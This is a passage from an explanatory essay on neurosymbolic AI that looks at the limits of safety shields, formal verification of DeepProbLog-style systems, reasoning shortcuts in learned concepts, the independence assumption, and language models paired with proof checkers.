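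The 2023 theorems concern whether the agent obeys the rules, taking the networks' readings as given, and they do not guarantee full obedience. The safety theorem guarantees an improvement over the unshielded policy, not a minimum level of safety. The shield removes an unsafe action completely only if the program assigns it zero probability of being safe. Chatterji and Acar note that the method does not guarantee safety at each step, only more safety in expectation. The other theorem states that training converges to an optimal policy if the agent has perfect safety information in every situation, which assumes that perception has been solved.

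Neither theorem proves that the agent is safe in the real world. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, but the network gives it a probability of only 0.05. The program calculates a 0.955 probability that accelerating is safe, and the shield lowers the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.49. The true chance of a crash falls from 0.45 to 0.44. If the program also had a rule against braking when another car is close behind, wrongly detecting a car behind could make the agent accelerate more often. The theorem would still hold, because it compares the two policies using the program's probabilities, which can differ from the true ones.

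Some descriptions of this work leave out that condition. In AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), an article for general readers about the paper's award, the researchers call the resulting policies "safe-by-construction". *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on software for using these shields in the MiniHack games, promises "strong guarantees with respect to logical constraints", which is defensible if readers take "with respect to" literally.

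### Proofs about a known model

Before the work on shields, De Raedt took part in a project that aimed to prove more about AI systems. Verifying Learning Artificial Intelligence Systems, or VeriLearn, ran from 2018 to 2021 with a budget of about €2.6 million. On its website, KU Leuven argues that AI systems should be "mathematically verifiable" as well as transparent. The project's main question was how to combine machine learning with software verification, which uses mathematical methods to check that a program meets its requirements. The team planned to consider deep learning, but to start with models made of logic and probability because people can inspect them more easily than deep neural networks.

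One result was the model-checking method in *Lifted Model Checking for Relational MDPs* (Yang, Raskin and De Raedt, 2021), which acknowledges the VeriLearn grant. Model checking explores everything a system could do and decides whether a stated property holds. One test question is whether an agent moving blocks on a table can get block a onto block b within ten moves with probability at least 0.5, if each move succeeds nine times out of ten. Five blocks have 501 possible arrangements, but ten have more than 58 million. The method avoids listing them by treating interchangeable blocks as a group, so that "some block is on a" covers many arrangements. Within half an hour it could handle 15 blocks, while the established tools PRISM and STORM handled eight and nine. It works less well when objects differ from one another. On a road map, where each city has its own connections, it handled only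 eight cities.

These proofs cover long sequences of actions, but they require a complete and correct model of what every action does, and they involve no neural network. Yang and colleagues suggested using the method for safe reinforcement learning. Their later shield, from 2023, does not use a full model and therefore gives no guarantee over long sequences of actions.

Other Leuven researchers worked on verifying models learned from data. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) deals with models built from many decision trees, which may have to meet legal or fairness requirements. After the VeriLearn grant ended, KU Leuven kept the name for *The Verifying Learning AI Systems (VeriLearn) Workshop*, held at a European AI conference in 2023.

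### Proofs that include the network

In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (2025), Manginas, Manginas and colleagues extended the proof to cover the neural network. They work in Athens and London but study systems of the same type as DeepProbLog. They ask whether a small change to the input, such as slightly different pixel values, could change the system's conclusion.

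Because the compiled circuit is only arithmetic, they can attach it to the end of the network and pass the whole to existing software for verifying neural networks. The software replaces each number by a range and works out how far the output could move. One of their rules is that a car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and must otherwise do exactly one of braking and accelerating. The circuit for this rule computes

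brake + accelerate × (1 − red light) × (1 − car in front)

Suppose that small changes to the image can move "brake" between 0.6 and 0.9, "accelerate" between 0.1 and 0.4, "red light" between 0.3 and 0.4, and "car in front" between 0.1 and 0.2. The lowest possible result is 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648. This is above 0.5, so the system provably still satisfies the rule. The highest result is 1.152, which is impossible for a probability. The range is too wide because the method ignores that the probabilities of braking and accelerating must add up to 1. The method can therefore fail to certify a robust system, but it never certifies one that isn't robust.

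Exact ranges would be better but take a lot of computation. Manginas and colleagues show that the extreme values occur where each input is at one end of its range, which leaves up to 2^n combinations to check for n inputs. In general, the problem is even harder than the counting problem behind ProbLog. The approximation lost little accuracy in their test on adding digits. With five digits and pixel changes of up to 0.001, it certified 76.67% of the examples, compared with 78.31% for a method with exact ranges for the circuit.

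Manginas and colleagues also tested the driving rule on real dashcam images, using one network to detect red lights and cars and another to choose the action. The method certified 96.82% of the test images against pixel changes of up to 0.00001, but only 6.21% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store is about 0.004. The certificates therefore cover changes far smaller than a raindrop or a shadow would cause. They expect that networks trained with verification in mind could be certified against much larger changes.

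Even a certificate for large changes would not prove that the car is safe, because the rule refers to the networks' outputs. If one network misses a red light and the other accelerates, the system still satisfies the rule and can be proved to keep satisfying it. Proving that the car is safe would also require a limit on how often, and under what conditions, the detector is wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda from October, cites two approaches to this problem, one that puts statistical bounds on perception errors depending on the state of the system and another that verifies autonomous systems one scenario at a time.

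## Whether the reasoning can be interpreted and trusted

The claim that this design deserves more trust than an ordinary neural network rests on five premises:

- People can read the rules.
- The answers follow from the rules.
- The concepts mean what their names say. A concept is an intermediate symbol that the network predicts and the rules use, such as "this image is a 3".
- The probabilities are reliable.
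- Purely neural systems cannot offer the same.

Building logic into the architecture gives people readable rules and answers that follow from them, which is an advantage when the rules are correct. The design does not guarantee the other premises behind the claim to trustworthiness, and members of the Leuven group accept this at least for the meaning of concepts. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) regard such models as interpretable by design when the reasoning is not too complex and each symbol has the same meaning in the network and the rules. They write that even then, an explanation shows how the answer follows from the symbols but not how the network arrived at them.

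### Right answers from wrong concepts

DeepProbLog usually learns from final answers, without labels for the concepts. It can therefore learn to give correct answers using concepts that do not mean what their names say, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Suppose the training data for the addition program contain only two kinds of example, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2. A classifier that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1 gets all of them right:

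| Images | Correct reading | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (in training) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 0 and 2 (in training) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 1 and 2 (new) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

More examples of the same two kinds would not help, because the shortcut makes no errors on them. Adding the example 0 + 0 = 0 rules out the shortcut, which would treat it as 1 + 1 and answer 2.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) proved in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that one can count such solutions. They assume that each input shows definite concepts and that these determine the answer. The count is then the number of ways to map true concepts to predicted ones that give the right answer for every combination in the training data. In the example there are two. If the classifier reads 0 as 0, it must read 1 and 2 correctly to get the sums right, and if it reads 0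 as 1, only the shortcut gives the right sums. One mapping is always the intended one, and any others are shortcuts. The count depends mainly on the rules and the data, so the problem isn't peculiar to DeepProbLog. Marconato and colleagues also found it in systems that put logic in the loss.

The full addition task has no shortcuts if one classifier reads each image separately. Two images of a 7 add up to 14, and a classifier that reads both the same way can only get 14 by reading them as 7s. The same argument works for every digit, so the high scores on addition in the DeepLog experiments reflect correct reading. Without separate reading, a model can learn a shortcut even from complete data. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on all combinations of two digits until they had 30 models that fitted the data almost perfectly, and 96.7% of these had learned a shortcut. When they forced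 the network to read each digit separately, none had.

Some rules allow shortcuts however much data there is. If a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, a network can mistake pedestrians for red lights and still stop every time. In their survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out that this mistake doesn't make the answers less accurate or less consistent with the rules. A user who only needs correct answers of the same kind as in training may never notice it.

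The harm appears when someone relies on the concepts themselves. If the system had to explain why it stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would cite a red light that isn't there. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on when pedestrians are on the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would also be worth little, because it would apply to whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian.

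### What the remedies cost

Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies in 2023. One task was digit addition with only 16 of the 100 possible pairs in the training data, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then exchange the even and odd digits and still get every training sum right. The other task used real dashcam images, from which the system had to predict 21 concepts and choose among four actions. The table gives the F1 score, which combines how many predictions are correct with how many true cases the system finds, on a scale from 0 to 100:

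| Training method | Sums | Digits | Driving actions | Driving concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 85.1 | 0.1 | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a penalty for neglecting some concepts | 98.1 | 0.1 | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 91.9 | 88.0 | 68.3 | 61.7 |

On the digits, DeepProbLog got most sums right but read almost no digits correctly. The two remedies helped only when the researchers combined them. On the driving images, training with concept labels made concept predictions much better but action predictions slightly worse. Shortcuts don't explain all the remaining errors. A network trained only on concept labels scored just 60.3, and some of the human labels, especially those needed for left turns, were poor.

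An easier remedy is to train the same network on several tasks. In the example above, asking for products as well as sums would expose the shortcut, because it reads 0 × 2 as 1 × 1 and so gets 1 instead of 0. When Marconato and colleagues tried this with few training pairs, the F1 score for digits rose from 0.0 with sums alone to 99.8 with both. But someone has to find a second task that uses the same concepts and distinguishes the ones the first task confuses. For the car, this could be a task in which pedestrians and red lights call for different actions.

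The survey's latest version, from August 2026, reviews ten kinds of remedy and concludes that nobody has yet found an effective one that avoids the substantial cost of labelling concepts. It also describes a 2023 theorem by Wang and colleagues that is more hopeful for tasks like addition. If one classifier reads every input separately and the rule gives a different answer for each repeated concept (two 0s, two 1s and so on), the classifier will learn the concepts from enough correct answers. The guarantee may require a lot of data, though. Halving the permitted error in reading digits takes roughly four times as many examples when each example has two digits, and roughly 16 times as many when each has four.

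Two papers from 2026 look at the rules instead of the labels. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints together in a single matrix and find that the way a system connects its rules to the network strongly affects whether it learns shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines when the constraints allow only one meaning for the concepts. One necessary condition is that swapping two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another. The small addition example shows that this condition is not sufficient, because the correct reading and the shortcut both fit the training data even though no such swap turns the first into the second.

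Marra and colleagues also consider concept bottleneck models, neural networks that first predict named concepts and then use only those to reach an answer. These models rely on concept labels to tie names to meanings, so unlike DeepProbLog, they cannot learn digits from sums alone. Newer versions take the labels from pretrained vision-language models, which saves human work but can reproduce those models' mistakes. Users can correct individual concepts, provided they understand them.

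It is easy to misjudge how much supervision a task needs. Marra and colleagues describe a variant of digit addition in which the system receives three images, and its only supervision is the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. The system can always satisfy this rule by classifying every image as 0.

### Whether the probabilities can express doubt

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) argues that most systems of this type can't indicate uncertainty when they can't rule out a shortcut, because they treat the concepts in an input as independent of one another given that input.

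In one example, the system sees two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and has to say whether the digits differ. If it reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, its answers are still correct, so no one can tell from the answers whether it read the digits correctly. In 11 of 20 training runs, the network learned the digits the wrong way round and was highly confident in its wrong readings.

If the two digits differ, a model that reflected this doubt would give probability 0.5 to "0, then 1" and 0.5 to "1, then 0". A model that treats the digits as independent can express the doubt only by giving each digit a 0.5 probability of being a 1. That puts 0.25 on each of the four combinations, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", so the probability that the digits differ is only 0.5. Such a model therefore can't be certain that the digits differ while remaining unsure which is which. Van Krieken and colleagues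 prove that exceptions to this are extremely rare. They also trained a network that processes both images together and gives a probability to each combination. With a loss function that favours an even spread over the valid combinations, it solved the task and gave 0.5 to each of the two possible readings.

The reply from Leuven is that independent facts don't limit what a program can express. Derkinderen and colleagues show how to make earthquakes depend on burglaries in the alarm program. One network estimates the chance of an earthquake if there is a burglary, another estimates it if there is none, and a rule selects the estimate that applies. The same approach works for the two digits. A programmer can add the line

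```
0.5::swapped.
```

and a rule that reverses both readings if `swapped` is true. When the digits differ, there are then two possible worlds with probability 0.5 each, "0, then 1" and "1, then 0". The digits differ in both, so the program is certain of the answer and undecided about the digits.

Van Krieken and colleagues accept that additional facts can do this, but reply that the usual benchmarks have fixed programs without them. A programmer would also have to know about the shortcut to write the extra line, and could then simply label a few digits instead. In another Leuven paper, Kikaj and colleagues support part of the criticism. They write that adding dependencies by hand can make the number of rules grow exponentially, and that independent facts prevent the networks from learning dependencies themselves. Marra and colleagues seem right that independence is a modelling choice and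 that the criticism applies wherever a system imposes it. The programs people usually write don't express the doubt, although the language allows it.

*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) defends the independence assumption against a different charge. Van Krieken and others had argued that the assumption makes training arbitrarily favour one valid solution. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, who work at Örebro, attribute this effect to a loss function that uses only examples in which the constraint holds. When they trained DeepProbLog to recognise whether at most one of two traffic lights was on, and included examples with both lights on, the effect did not appear. It did appear when a single network chose directly among the four combinations of lights.

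This experiment doesn't test whether the independence assumption hides uncertainty. As van Krieken and colleagues point out, the traffic-light task has no reasoning shortcut, so there is no alternative interpretation to be uncertain about. The Örebro paper shows that assuming independence need not bias training when the data determine the correct interpretation, while van Krieken and colleagues show that it hides uncertainty when the data leave several interpretations open. They can both be right, although the Örebro paper's title is stronger than its experiment supports.

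Assuming independence causes a further difficulty when the input is ambiguous. If a truck blocks part of a car's view, the possible positions of two hidden pedestrians may depend on each other even for a perfect observer. Whatever the program assumes about dependence, its rules can't ensure that events the network gives a probability of 0.9 happen nine times out of ten, so someone still has to check this.

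### Language models with proof checkers

In April 2024, De Raedt said that language models "have no notion of logic or probability". If that is right, they could not offer what a logic program offers.

De Raedt also co-wrote *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), which proposes a test of these models' reasoning, and a follow-up, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025). The test uses 3-SAT puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the question is whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Random puzzles with few conditions per variable almost always have a solution, and those with many almost never do. At about 4.27 conditions per variable, roughly half have a solution, and puzzles near this point are the hardest. Researchers can therefore make the task harder without changing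 its subject or form. A model that depends on familiar patterns should do much worse near this point than elsewhere.

Tests of models from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which write proofs that a computer can check. Marra and colleagues cite AlphaProof, which solves olympiad-level mathematics problems in this way, and systems that combine language models with Lean, a program that checks proofs. De Raedt's statement about logic, taken literally, no longer holds, because a system with no notion of logic could hardly write these proofs. The proofs do not test his statement about probability.

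A narrower version of the argument for symbolic reasoning still holds. The proofs can be trusted because a symbolic program, the proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Marra and colleagues therefore present these systems as examples of neural and symbolic methods working together. A language model without a checker may well be right, but its output doesn't have this guarantee.

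This supports neurosymbolic AI in general more than the Leuven design in particular. A proof checker rejects a faulty proof from a language model, so the mistake only wastes time, but nothing rejects the reading when DeepProbLog's classifier misreads a digit. A language model with a checker therefore offers the stronger guarantee for problems that people can state entirely in symbols, such as properties of software. It has no such advantage with camera images, because a proof checker cannot determine whether there is a pedestrian in the picture. For these problems, the Leuven systems can carry the network's uncertainty through the rules to the answer, which a proof checker alone cannot do.

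### Rules that people do not write

Language models can write both proofs and rules. Using them to write rules could reduce the dependence on experts that Chatterji and Acar name as a limit of shields, but it makes it harder to assume the rules are correct. A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches what people want. Marra and colleagues warn that a model may provably satisfy a specification and still not behave as its user intended. If a language model had written the Car Racing rules, someone who understands driving would still have had to notice that speed was missing from them.

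A system can also learn its rules from data as well as its concepts, which allows more shortcuts. Full digit addition has no shortcuts when the rule is fixed and the same classifier reads every digit. But if the system also learns the rule, the classifier could read each digit as 9 minus its true value, and the system could learn to subtract the sum of the readings from 18. It would then read a 3 and a 5 as 6 and 4, and answer 18 − 10 = 8. The answer is correct for every pair of digits, although both the readings and the rule are wrong. Researchers call such cases joint reasoning shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* cites a 2025 proof that eliminating the joint shortcuts that give each concept one fixed reading also eliminates all the others.

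Anyone who reads the learned rule in this example can see that it isn't ordinary addition. But in a field where nobody knows the correct rule beforehand, a reader would have nothing to compare a learned rule with.
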